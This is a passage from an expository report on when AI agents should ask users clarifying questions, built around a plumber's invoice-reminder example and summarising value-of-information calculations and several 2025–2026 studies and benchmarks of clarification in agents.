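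Previews and drafts help only if they show what the agent guessed. If the recipient's name is hidden, the plumber might approve a polite message without noticing that it's going to the wrong person. The preview should begin with "To Karen Doyle, about invoice 118, $480". Even then, it won't reveal a payment that he doesn't know about, or which of his messages the agent read. OpenAI also warns that if a model asks people to confirm trivial actions, they may get used to confirming everything. The plumber may well stop checking the name after fifty correct drafts.

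A second AI system could do some of the inspecting. Zhu describes AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a supervisory system called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own and would estimate the consequences of an agent's proposed actions. It wouldn't get tired of reading drafts, but Zhu points out that it could still be wrong. He and his colleagues would combine such supervisors with software rules, monitoring, reversible actions and human approval for critical steps.

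Whether an action can be undone also depends on who has seen it. Deleting a calendar entry doesn't undo a notification Karen has already received. The gym's agent might have been able to restore the reservation a minute after cancelling it, but perhaps not an hour later, when the other person had seen the cancellation and made different plans.

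## When a clarifying question is worth asking

The agent can often avoid asking the plumber a question by adding a calendar note and leaving an unsent draft to Karen. But if Karen has to hear from him today, or the only email tool sends immediately, the agent must choose an interpretation or ask. Asking makes sense when the answer could lead the agent to a better action and the improvement is worth more than the trouble of answering.

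### The value of an answer

The *value of information* is the best outcome the agent can expect after it hears the answer, minus the best outcome it can expect if it acts now. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* writes this as

> *V*(*a* | *h*) = E[ max E[*U*(*y*) | *h*, *a*, *o*] ] − max E[*U*(*y*) | *h*]

Here *h* is the conversation so far, *a* is a question the agent might ask, *o* is the user's answer, and *y* is the outcome the agent produces. The utility *U*(*y*) is a number for how good that outcome is for this user. E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability, and "max" means that the agent picks the *y* with the highest expected utility. In the first term, the agent picks after receiving the answer, and the outer E averages over the answers the user might give. In the second term, it picks knowing only *h*.

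Suppose the agent can either put a note in the plumber's calendar or email Karen. A correct reading is worth 10 points. A note to the plumber is worth −2 if he meant a customer, and an email to Karen is worth −50 if he meant himself. The agent thinks there is a 0.8 chance that he means himself and a 0.2 chance that he means Karen:

- Note: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6
- Email: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−50) = −38

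If the agent acts now, its expected value is 7.6 at best. With a reliable answer, it gets 10 whichever meaning the user intended, so the answer is worth 2.4.

Now reverse the probabilities. This is the position of an agent that goes only by the plumber's past reminders:

- Note: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−2) = 0.4
- Email: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2

The best it can expect is now 0.4, and the answer is worth 9.6.

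In the second case he probably means Karen, but the agent should still write the note if it can't ask. Of five such emails, four would be right and earn 40 points in total, but the fifth would lose 50. Four of five notes would be wrong, but each wrong note would lose only 2 points. The agent should act on the more likely reading only if the two mistakes are about equally bad, or if one reading is much more likely than the other. With these numbers, the email is the better guess only if the chance that he means Karen is above five in six.

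| Chance he means Karen | Better guess | Expected result | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Note | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| 20% | Note | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 50% | Note | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 80% | Note | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| 95% | Email | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 99% | Email | 9.4 | 0.6 |

The agent is most uncertain at 50%, but the question is worth more at 80%, so a rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure" would work badly here. The agent is 80% sure in both the 20% and 80% rows, so the rule would treat them alike, although the question is worth four times as much in the 80% row. The rule would also let the agent email Karen without asking at 95%, where the question is still worth 3 points.

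The numbers are invented. A real agent would have to estimate its own, and an overconfident agent will underestimate the value of asking. That value also depends on the agent's other options. If it could leave both a note and an unsent draft, and that was worth 9 points whichever he meant, his answer would add only 1 point.

The answer to a question can tell the agent a lot about the user without helping it decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights by the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help with the choice, whereas asking about a deadline for arrival could settle it. The paper traces the distinction between information and its value for a decision to a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. Similarly, the plumber's agent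 might learn a good deal by asking how long he has known Karen and still not know whom to write to.

A question can also be useless by itself but make the next one useful. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the plumber means himself and a 0.4 chance for each of two customers, and that emailing the wrong customer also loses 50 points. The agent asks, "Is this for a customer?" If he says yes, guessing between the two customers would lose 20 points on average, so the agent would still do better to write the note and lose 2. It would write the note whether he said yes or no, so by the formula the question is worth nothing. But after a "yes", asking "Which one?" is worth 12 points, and the two questions together are worth 9.6. An agent that looks only one question ahead would ask neither. It could avoid the problem by asking "Who should this go to?", which gets both answers at once.

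### What a question costs

If the burden of answering is equivalent to 3 points for the plumber, the agent should act without asking when the answer is worth 2.4 points and ask when it is worth 9.6. Eric Horvitz included this comparison in his 1999 principles for software that shares the initiative with its user. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* quotes his second principle, on "uncertainty about a user's goals", and his fifth, which recommends "dialog to resolve key uncertainties" and takes the burden of that dialogue into account.

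Delay makes asking less valuable. The table above assumes that the plumber answers immediately. If he answers three hours later, when Karen has left for the airport, the right email might be worth 6 points instead of 10. At an 80% chance that he means Karen, the value of asking falls from 9.6 to 6.4, which is probably still enough to justify asking. At 20%, it falls from 2.4 to 1.6. The agent also needs a default in case he never answers. In this example it should write the note, since that is the better guess in both cases.

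How much a clarifying question disrupts someone's work depends on when the agent asks it. The plumber can answer "For you or for Karen?" in two seconds while he still has his phone in his hand. If the agent asks when he is under a sink, he has to crawl out, wipe his hands, answer, and then find his place again.

People get tired of answering questions as they add up. To model this, *Learning to Clarify* uses an "impatient" simulated user, who becomes more likely to stop with each further question and answers about two-thirds of those allowed. The researchers chose that pattern by judgement and didn't measure it. In their experiment with real people, participants could answer up to 15 questions per task but typically answered three, even with a bonus for good results. Asking a trivial question can therefore keep the agent from getting an answer to an important one. If the agent first asks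 about the tone of the email, the plumber may stop answering before it asks who should receive it.

In some tests, including some of the CLEAT benchmarks, questions and tool calls count towards the same turn limit, so asking a question can leave the agent too few turns to finish the job.

The plumber may also be unable to answer a question such as "What is the invoice's record ID?", though he could easily answer "Which customer?" To study this problem, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed some of the information a programmer would need from bug reports, then had two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, write questions about 500 of these reports. They counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer, although a real user might know more or less than that. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see, copy or run, such as an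 error message or a version number. They also tended to require precise values and only a little information at a time. Unanswerable questions included ones about the order in which the program's internal components ran.

When the models asked more questions, users could answer a smaller share of them, and the coding agent's success levelled off. In a later experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a model to ask questions but did not reward it for asking ones that users could answer. The agent then solved 24.4% of the problems, compared with 22.4% when no questions were asked. The researchers think useless exchanges cluttered the material the agent worked with. If so, an unanswerable question may make the agent's work worse as well as waste the user's time.

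None of these studies measured how much an interruption annoys or tires people. They counted questions, words and minutes, which are easier to measure but may miss much of what the plumber would complain about.

### Asking at the start or midway

An agent can ask the plumber fewer questions by waiting until a problem arises. Suppose the invoice doesn't match his quote for one reminder in 50. If the agent always asks in advance, "What should I do if the invoice doesn't match your quote?", he answers 50 questions to settle one real case. If it checks the invoice first and asks only when it finds a mismatch, he answers one. That question is also easier to answer, because he doesn't have to imagine every way in which an invoice and a quote might differ. The agent can ask, "You quoted Karen $480 plus parking, but the invoice is for $480. Shall I send it anyway?"

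Looking first can also make a question unnecessary, as when the accounts show only one unpaid invoice.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* tests a Clarifier that decides after each tool call whether to ask the user something. In simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, an untrained Clarifier consulted the user 4.2 times per task, and the agent succeeded slightly less often than with no Clarifier at all. The researchers then trained it with a reward for exchanges that raised the model's estimated probability of the user's true goal. The trained version consulted the user 1.3 times per task, and success rose from 15.4% to 17.8%. During training, the simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific, relevant questions; otherwise, the Clarifier could have earned the reward by asking something generic.

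Waiting to ask has risks. By the time the agent finds the mismatch, the plumber may be under a sink and unable to answer, and any work based on a wrong reading is wasted. More seriously, the agent may never notice that there was a decision to make. The agent should ask whom the reminder is for just after the plumber types the instruction, because the answer affects everything that follows and he can give it most easily then. Questions about particular records can wait until the agent has opened them, as long as it asks before it sends anything.

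### Training an assistant on hidden details

An agent can use the formula to decide which questions are worth asking only if it can predict how much each answer will help. *Learning to Clarify*, published in October 2026, describes a way to train an assistant to make these predictions, with image generation as the task. The method starts from complete descriptions, so the researchers know exactly what each request leaves out.

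The researchers used detailed descriptions of photographs, written by people. One language model split each description into details and gave each detail an importance score and a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the car red?" The researchers then hid between 1 and 15 of the details, favouring the important ones, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. Another model played the user, with access to the whole description and instructions to answer only what the assistant asked.

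The assistant was Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model with openly available weights. It read the request, asked its questions and wrote a final description for an image generator. A judge, also a language model, then checked which of the hidden details the final description contained:

> reward = hidden details recovered ÷ hidden details

Asking a question brought no reward unless the assistant used the answer. The assistant made 32 attempts at each request, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Many attempts tended to include the details that the assistant could guess from the request alone, so including them gave an attempt little advantage.

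In tests with the simulated user, the assistant asked one question for each hidden detail and recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it wasn't allowed to ask anything, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from better questions, not better guesses. When it could decide for itself when to stop, it usually asked too few questions, and its recovery rate was 7.2 to 13.3 percentage points lower, depending on the version and the user. A second version, trained with the impatient user, did no better with impatient users than the version trained with patient ones, so the tests gave no evidence that it had learned to ask the most valuable questions first.

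The researchers then ran a preregistered study, with the plan recorded in advance, of 76 people. Each person did six rounds (the study's "456 sessions" in total), three with the untrained assistant and three with the trained one. In each round, the participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt intended to reproduce it, and answered up to 15 questions from the assistant, one at a time, stopping whenever they liked. The generator then produced a single image. The researchers relaxed one planned time limit for including participants, which affected three people.

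| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Duration in seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Tokens generated by the assistant | 5,563 | 2,698 |
| Gain in similarity, final text to full description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity, final image to photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The similarity figures compare numerical summaries of texts or images, where 1 is a perfect match. The gain is the improvement over the participant's first prompt. After adjustment for the photograph and the number of questions, the trained assistant's advantage was 0.0337 for the text (95% confidence interval 0.0159 to 0.0515) and 0.0141 for the image (0.0045 to 0.0237). Participants answered 2.27 fewer questions with it, after adjustment for the photograph (1.72 to 2.82). The advantage was clearest when they answered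 three to five questions, and no difference was significant when they answered none or one.

The trained assistant roughly doubled the gains, but they were small to begin with. Participants' first prompts were about 74 words long, far more than the plumber's six, so there was less missing detail to recover. The study also didn't establish that people liked the resulting images more. With both assistants, the images moved further from the photograph on one of the four similarity measures, though by less with the trained one.

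Participants finished sooner with the trained assistant, even though they had more to read and write. It asked fewer questions, but its questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer. The researchers hypothesize that people stop once they feel they have said enough.

The study is good evidence that practice with simulated users can teach an assistant to ask real users better questions. It is much weaker evidence about when to ask, because the assistant asked a question at every turn and only the participant could end the exchange. Participants could also see the photograph throughout, whereas the plumber has no picture of the right reminder and may not know what he wants until the agent asks.

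The training reward also counted every hidden detail equally. That may do little harm in a picture, and weighting the scores by importance did not change the assistants' ranking. For the bill, it would count the email's tone as much as its recipient, although the plumber can lose a customer if the email goes to the wrong person.

### Three other ways to reward a question

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) describe CIGAsk, a method that separates a question's usefulness from the decision to ask it. CLEAT rewards the result of the whole task. CLARITI, a model by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, learns from four properties of the questions themselves. All three teams tested their methods with simulated users.

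| Method | What earns the reward | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGAsk | Answers that help, and asking only when the query is ambiguous | Questions about financial tables | Asked about 87.3% of ambiguous queries and 26.0% of clear ones |
| CLEAT | A better task result than the agent gets by going ahead | Travel planning, customer service and incomplete requests | Best average score in all ten settings |
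| CLARITI | Questions that are new, specific, answerable and relevant | Incomplete bug reports | Solved 36.8% with 3.0 questions; GPT-5's questions solved 35.6% with 5.1 |

To score a clarifying question, CIGAsk has a fixed copy of the model estimate the probability of the correct final answer with and without the user's reply. The reward depends on the difference. In one test, a user wanted a figure from a table that covered two years. A model that had only been prompted asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request and got a wrong figure. The model trained with CIGAsk asked which period the user meant, and then answered correctly.

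A separate reward teaches the model when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query, and loses 0.3 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear query. When Li and colleagues removed this reward, the model asked about only 17.1% of ambiguous queries. More of its questions also failed, often because it made up the user's answer after writing the question. When they removed the score for usefulness instead, the model still asked about 76.3% of ambiguous queries, but its answers after asking were less accurate.

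They conclude that prompting alone isn't enough, because prompted models either ask about every query or ask vague questions that don't recover the missing information. The evidence for constant asking is weak, since the system that always asked had been instructed to do so. Another prompted system, which could choose whether to ask, arguably did worse, because it asked about 41.0% of clear queries but only 32.9% of ambiguous ones. But these systems ran on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, so the finding may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

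CLEAT comes closest to the value-of-information formula. During training, it stops the agent at some point in a task and runs the rest of the task several times with the same hidden user goal. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in others it goes ahead as it normally would. The value of the question is the average result with it minus the average result without it. A small additional model learns to predict this value, and the agent asks whenever the prediction is above zero.

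The comparison measures how much the answer helps this particular agent. The formula assumes that the agent makes the best possible use of the answer, but a real agent may ignore or misread it, and then asking gains nothing. The answer's value also changes during training. If the agent learns to handle a missing detail sensibly on its own, it no longer needs to ask about it. Huang and colleagues therefore keep measuring as the agent improves, and freezing the predictions early lowered the scores in all six settings where they tried it. When they chose practice questions by how much the answers revealed, rather than by how much they helped, success on airline tasks fell from 35.0% to 23.3%, perhaps because the agent used up its turns on questions that were informative but didn't help.

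On IN3, a benchmark that mixes complete and underspecified instructions, the agent asked a clarifying question for 85.6% of the underspecified ones. An agent that always asks would score 100% on this measure. The agent's judgment of whether to ask was correct for 83.95% of all instructions, with every needless question counted as an error, compared with 77.47% for the next best method.

CLEAT can subtract a penalty for each question, but sets it to zero when a benchmark doesn't specify one. In those tests, the agent should ask even if the expected improvement is tiny. That would be a poor rule for the plumber under the sink. Anyone using CLEAT with real people would first have to set a penalty that reflects how much of their attention a question takes.

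Vijayvargiya and colleagues also considered rewarding the final result, but a coding agent can take up to 30 steps per attempt, and running it for every set of questions would have taken too much computing time. Instead, they measured which kinds of missing information were most strongly associated with failure. Error messages and similar details came out highest, though the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking. CLARITI then received larger rewards for questions about those details. Its questions had to pass other checks first, so that it couldn't earn a reward by asking for something already in the report or repeating the same stock questions.

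CLARITI and GPT-5 did about equally well on 250 bug reports, with a difference of only three successes. CLARITI's clearer advantage was that it needed about two fewer questions per report. Even so, only 37.3% of its questions were about information that was in the full report but missing from the shortened one. For one report, GPT-5 nano asked only for information it already had, GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, and CLARITI asked nothing. Nobody had trained CLARITI specifically to stay silent, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues think it learned to do so because poor questions received so little reward in training.

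## How far clarifying dialogue reduces misinterpretation

Suppose the plumber is still holding his phone when the agent replies, "Who should this go to?" He answers, "Karen Doyle." The agent sees that she has one unpaid invoice and asks, "Shall I email her now?" He says yes. It then asks, "If she hasn't paid in a week, should I write to her again?" and he answers, "Ask me first."

The small version of his instruction counted earlier left 120 sensible courses of action. His three answers reduce them to one:

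| Answer | Decision it settles | Courses of action left |
|---|---|---|
| "Karen Doyle" | Who receives it and, because she has one unpaid invoice, which bill | 24 |
| "Yes" | When, and by what channel | 2 |
| "Ask me first" | Whether it repeats | 1 |

The agent still has to choose the wording and decide which records to open, but it now has the recipient and subject of the reminder. The dialogue works because the agent detected that information was missing, asked a question the user could answer, and acted on the answer. Real systems are less reliable at all three.

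### Removing details and letting the agent ask

It is hard to test agents on instructions like the plumber's, because only he can say what the right result would have been. Researchers therefore usually start with a complete task that has a known test of success, and have a language model remove some of the details. Another language model, the simulated user, keeps the complete version and answers the agent's questions. The researchers then compare how often the agent succeeds with the full instruction (*F*), with the incomplete one and no questions (*I*), and with the incomplete one plus questions (*C*):

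> share of lost performance recovered = (*C* − *I*) ÷ (*F* − *I*)

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time with full instructions, 30% with incomplete ones and 60% after asking clarifying questions, it has recovered 30 of the 50 percentage points it lost, or 60% of the loss. A recovered share of 0% means the questions didn't help, and a negative share means they lowered the success rate.

Papers often report the same result in ways that sound better than 60%. For example, this agent reached 75% of its full performance (60 ÷ 80), and asking doubled its success rate (from 30% to 60%).

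### Noticing a gap, asking about it and using the answer

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to 500 reports of problems in real Python software. GPT-4o condensed each report into a summary meant to be too vague for the agent to solve the problem. It also played the user, with access to the original report, the developers' comments and the names of the files that needed changing. If the agent asked about anything else, GPT-4o replied, "I don't have that information."

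The first test was whether agents could tell a summary from a full report. Each agent received one or the other at random and could choose whether to ask questions. The researchers tried three prompts, from a neutral one to one that strongly encouraged questions. These are the results for the prompt that suited each model best:

| Model | Correct decisions | Summaries it didn't ask about | Full reports it asked about anyway |
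|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 84% | 9% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69% | 31% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 63% | 66% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Deciding by coin toss would be correct 50% of the time. Llama asked about almost everything when encouraged, but with the neutral prompt it asked about only 43% of the summaries and 46% of the full reports. Qwen never asked with any prompt. The two best models, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.5, depended heavily on encouragement. With the neutral prompt, Sonnet 4 failed to ask for clarification on 44% of the summaries, and Sonnet 3.5 on 81%.

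To test the other two abilities, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agent to ask questions. The prompt told it that the user was holding back useful details, and allowed at most three exchanges. Qwen now asked the most questions, an average of 6.0 per problem, and Llama the fewest, 2.6. Llama's questions were also rather general. In one case it asked about known workarounds, which the user had no information about. Sonnet 4 learned almost as much as Qwen with an average of 4.0 questions, because it looked through the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there.

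After asking clarifying questions, Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with full reports, Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku about 80%, DeepSeek 59% and Llama 54%. Asking raised success by up to 74% compared with working from the summary alone. The paper once describes the 80% as a share of the performance "gap", which would be a much stronger result, but its detailed account compares success after asking with success on the full reports. For example, a model that solved 100 problems with full reports, 46 with summaries and 80 after asking would reach 80% of its full-report performance and improve by 74% over summaries, but it would close 63% of the gap.

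Models didn't always use the user's answers well. When the user told Qwen which files to change, it often searched the code for them anyway. It solved 52.4% of the problems where it had received the file names and 55.4% of those where it hadn't. Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku got almost the same amount of information from the user, but Sonnet fixed 39.6% of the problems and Haiku 26.8%, because Haiku was weaker at programming to begin with.

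The newest of these six models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a current agent would do. They do show why the three abilities need separate tests, because Qwen could ask useful questions but never did when it had the choice.

### Which gaps questions can repair

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which the data company Scale AI released in February 2026, is a broader test of newer models. It contains 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three benchmarks: 100 from MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use; 85 from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair. Each version lacks one or two details of the original task.

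A language model proposed which details to remove, but Pu and colleagues didn't rely on its opinion of how much they mattered. They ran agents on each version several times, without letting them ask questions, and sorted the gaps by the results:

- An *outcome-critical* gap made every attempt fail (121 versions).
- A *divergent* gap led to different results, with some successes (94 versions).
- A *benign* gap did no harm, because the agents reliably worked out what was missing (70 versions).

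If ten of the plumber's customers had unpaid invoices, leaving out the customer's name would be outcome-critical. Leaving out what hour to send the reminder might be divergent, and leaving out Karen's email address would be benign if it was in his records.

LHAW discarded versions of instructions that had turned into a different but complete task. For example, if "find all users between 18 and 34" loses its age range, the remaining "find all users" gives an agent no reason to ask anything. The plumber might make the same mistake by writing "remind my customers about their bills" when he means only the overdue ones. Leaving out such cases probably makes clarification look somewhat more effective than it would be in practice.

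Agents could then ask the simulated user questions through a tool. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded, which is generous by the plumber's standards, since he needs the first email to be right. Averaging the five models' scores on MCP-Atlas gives:

| Gap | Full instruction | Incomplete | Incomplete, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 95% | 10% | 63% |
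| Divergent | 97% | 65% | 73% |
| Benign | 97% | 94% | 94% |

Questions helped most when the agent couldn't succeed without the answer. They recovered about 62% of the lost performance for outcome-critical gaps and 24% for divergent ones. For benign gaps, there was almost nothing to recover, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse when it could ask.

The results behind these averages differ widely between models and kinds of work. The next table shows what share of the performance lost to outcome-critical gaps each model recovered, calculated from the published scores. The figures in brackets show the share of all runs, including those with harmless gaps, in which the model asked a question.

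| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% (73%) | 28% (48%) | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% (73%) | 30% (79%) | 6% (11%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% (63%) | 10% (18%) | 45% (12%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% (50%) | 21% (32%) | −10% (0%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% (97%) | 24% (87%) | 99% (81%) |

The paper prints slightly different scores for four of the models elsewhere, which would put the MCP-Atlas column between 39% and 70%.

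Sonnet 4.5 recovered 70% of its losses on MCP-Atlas, where it usually asked, but only 6% on code repair, where it seldom did. Huang and colleagues' estimate for AM-Bench was low for the same reason. In the office tasks, GPT-5.2 recovered only a quarter of its losses even though it asked in 87% of runs. These tasks were hard even with full instructions, and most remained unsolved after the agent got its answer.

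Two of the code-repair figures need particular care. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions there, so its −10% must be chance variation between runs, and the column covers only 31 versions. Without questions, GPT-5.2 had solved none of the outcome-critical versions and all of the others, which suggests that its own runs had been used to sort them. If so, some of the later successes behind its 99% may have come simply from trying again.

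Agents that asked questions averaged between one and two per run. To see whether more questions would help, Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions in 300 runs, and its average progress through the tasks rose by 16.7 percentage points. When told that the user was waiting to help, it asked more than twice as many questions (266), and the gain was about 50% larger, at 25.6 points.

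LHAW's tasks left details out altogether, whereas the plumber used a vague phrase, "the bill". A side experiment with Gemini 3 Flash suggests that vague phrases may be worse than missing details. The model completed 29.6% of office tasks after the researchers deleted details, but only 19.2% when they replaced the details with vague phrases such as "the file". Such a phrase can lead an agent to assume that it knows which file the user means, while an obvious gap may prompt it to ask.

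### Well-sourced answers to the wrong question

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, published in October 2026, found that agents that research a question and write a report rarely asked for clarification. To learn what people leave out, the study collected queries from three junior researchers who had rephrased a question after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 pairs of first and final queries, the final query added something new. The most common addition was the question's scope, such as a period or place (45% of pairs), followed by a technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%).

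The researchers removed these kinds of detail from queries in three benchmarks and tested three agents: DR Tulu-8B, Tongyi-DR, and GPT-5.4 with search tools. When they removed all three kinds at once, the agents responded as follows, with the range across the benchmarks:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
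| GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

Answer quality, scored against what the original query had asked for, fell by 26% to 65%. Losing the scope or a technical term usually did more harm than losing a preference. The answers' citations still supported their claims about as well as before. One query asked about using the inhaled drug tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the answer turned mainly to patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A reader who checked the citations might find nothing wrong with that answer, just as the plumber might not notice that a polite, accurate email was about the wrong invoice.

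Reports with a stated assumption often lost more quality than reports by agents that hadn't noticed the gap, but stating the assumption didn't necessarily cause the loss. Agents are probably more likely to notice a serious gap than a minor one, which would mean the two groups of queries weren't equally difficult.

Nobody answered these agents' questions, so the study measures how much missing details lowered their scores, but not how much of that loss a dialogue would have recovered. A reply that only asks a question also can't contain the information the user wanted. If such replies were included in the averages, they would have lowered the score of GPT-5.4, the agent that asked most.

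### Answers that led to worse guesses

In a planning experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan found that asking could make a model worse at identifying what a person wanted. They generated 500 problems in five standard domains, including stacking blocks, delivering packages by truck and operating planetary rovers. In each, a person had several goals but had told a robot only some of them. A language model saw the stated goals and the plan the person expected the robot to follow, and had to name all the goals. An answer was correct only if it named every goal and no others.

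The models asked no questions on their own initiative, but this is weak evidence that they wouldn't ask in an ordinary conversation. The prompts contained the question "What do you think all of their goals could be?" and instructions for formatting the final answer, so a model that replied with a question would have failed to follow its instructions.

In the second part, Sikes and Sreedharan explicitly told the models to write questions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which played the person and knew all the goals, answered them. The models then tried again to name the goals. Only Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-27B completed enough problems in all five domains for a comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after, for two wordings of the prompt:

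| Domain | Gemma, first wording | Gemma, second wording | Qwen, first wording | Qwen, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 → 42 | 11 → 47 | 19 → 27 | 18 → 28 |
| Childsnack | 20 → 18 | 17 → 22 | 24 → 13 | 20 → 11 |
| Driverlog | 31 → 32 | 16 → 30 | 39 → 31 | 33 → 36 |
| Rovers | 22 → 21 | 13 → 25 | 52 → 37 | 43 → 32 |
| Satellite | 4 → 8 | 1 → 10 | 12 → 11 | 1 → 11 |

Gemma improved a lot in Blocksworld, and in every domain under the second wording. Qwen's score fell by 15 points in Rovers under the first wording. Even at its best, Gemma got more than half of the problems wrong, although the simulated person often listed all the goals and the model only had to copy them.

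At other times, the simulated person gave bad answers. It falsely told one model that the list of goals in the problem file was complete. The models also added too many goals after asking questions. With the first wording, the share of Qwen's answers that included goals the person didn't have rose from about 11% before asking to 36% afterwards. An agent that does this might hear from the plumber that Karen is a regular customer and wrongly assume that he also wants to offer her a discount.

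These models were all fairly small, and block-stacking puzzles in a formal language are very different from an email to a customer. Still, the results show that a dialogue can go wrong after the agent has asked a good question.

### Simulated users have all the answers

The simulated users in these studies differ from the plumber in ways that mostly favour clarification. They have the complete specification, reply at once and never get bored. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may be more cooperative than real people. The user in LHAW discusses only the missing details and tells the agent to use its best judgement about everything else, which lets the agent know when it has asked about the wrong thing. A real plumber may answer a pointless question as readily as an important one, and he may stop answering early, as participants in the image-generation study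 typically did.

The planning experiment is an exception because its simulated person sometimes gave false answers. But a language model produced those answers, and its errors may not resemble the ones people make.

*DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes simulated users more difficult by giving them five personalities, including one that answers vaguely, one that avoids giving details and one that is always in a hurry. It also introduces mistaken beliefs and unclear wording as well as missing information. These faults cut performance by about 40%, and how much dialogue helped depended on the fault and the personality.

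Bao and colleagues also found that clarification helped when the agent could inspect a system's state directly, as with a database, but made results worse when it worked through online services whose state it couldn't inspect. They attribute the worse results to the extra conversation overloading the model's context. The plumber's email and calendar are online services, although his agent can read what is in them. The gains in LHAW may therefore not carry over to every kind of tool.

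The measured benefit of asking questions also depends on the choice of tasks. On MCP-Atlas, the five models' average success fell from 96% to 44% when details were missing, and rose to 73% with questions. But Pu and colleagues chose to make half of the gaps outcome-critical, and a different mix would have produced different averages. Nobody knows the mix in ordinary requests. The summaries in Ambig-SWE were vaguer than the incomplete reports programmers write, which tend to keep more error messages and fragments of code, so questions had more missing information to recover.

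The tests have another limit, which a more realistic user wouldn't remove. The researchers could delete only details that somebody had already written down, so every gap had a known answer. The full instruction was also the standard for complete success, so an agent that recovered 100% of its lost performance on the plumber's long specification would only do as well as one that had read all of it. Both would still email Karen an hour after she had paid.

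## What remains ambiguous after the questions are answered

The plumber has now told his agent to send Karen Doyle a reminder about invoice 118 immediately. The agent has no more questions and gets ready to act. *Residual ambiguity* is whatever is still unclear about the user's intent at that moment. Here it includes whether to email or text Karen, and whether to write again if she doesn't pay.

### Measuring it in bits

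Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options, so *N* equally likely options leave log₂ *N* bits. The small version of the plumber's instruction had 144 courses of action, which is 7.2 bits if they are all equally likely. (This keeps the 24 senseless ones, to make the arithmetic simple.)

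| Decision | Possible answers | Bits | Has he settled it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 2 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Bill | 3 | 1.6 | Yes |
| Time | 4 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Channel | 3 | 1.6 | No |
| Repetition | 2 | 1.0 | No |

His answers remove 4.6 bits and leave six courses of action, or 2.6 bits.

In practice, some options are more likely than others. If *p* is the probability of each option, the general formula is

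> *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If the agent gives a 90% chance to a single email and 2% to each of the other five courses, only 0.7 bits of uncertainty remain. But this figure measures the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. An agent that is certain about the wrong invoice has zero bits of uncertainty. The figure also counts differences that don't matter to the user. The plumber would have been happy with any of four courses, but an agent split evenly among them would still have 2 bits of uncertainty.

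More seriously, the figure of 2.6 bits covers only the decisions on the list, and nobody can add bits for decisions that nobody has thought of. If the list also included three levels of tone and the choice of whether to attach the invoice, the six remaining courses of action would become 36, or 5.2 bits. The residual ambiguity would appear to double, although the errand is the same.

A model can instead describe the goal in its own words. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* records a model's belief before a question by having the model summarise what it thinks the user wants, using only the conversation so far. But that summary also leaves out whatever the model hasn't considered.

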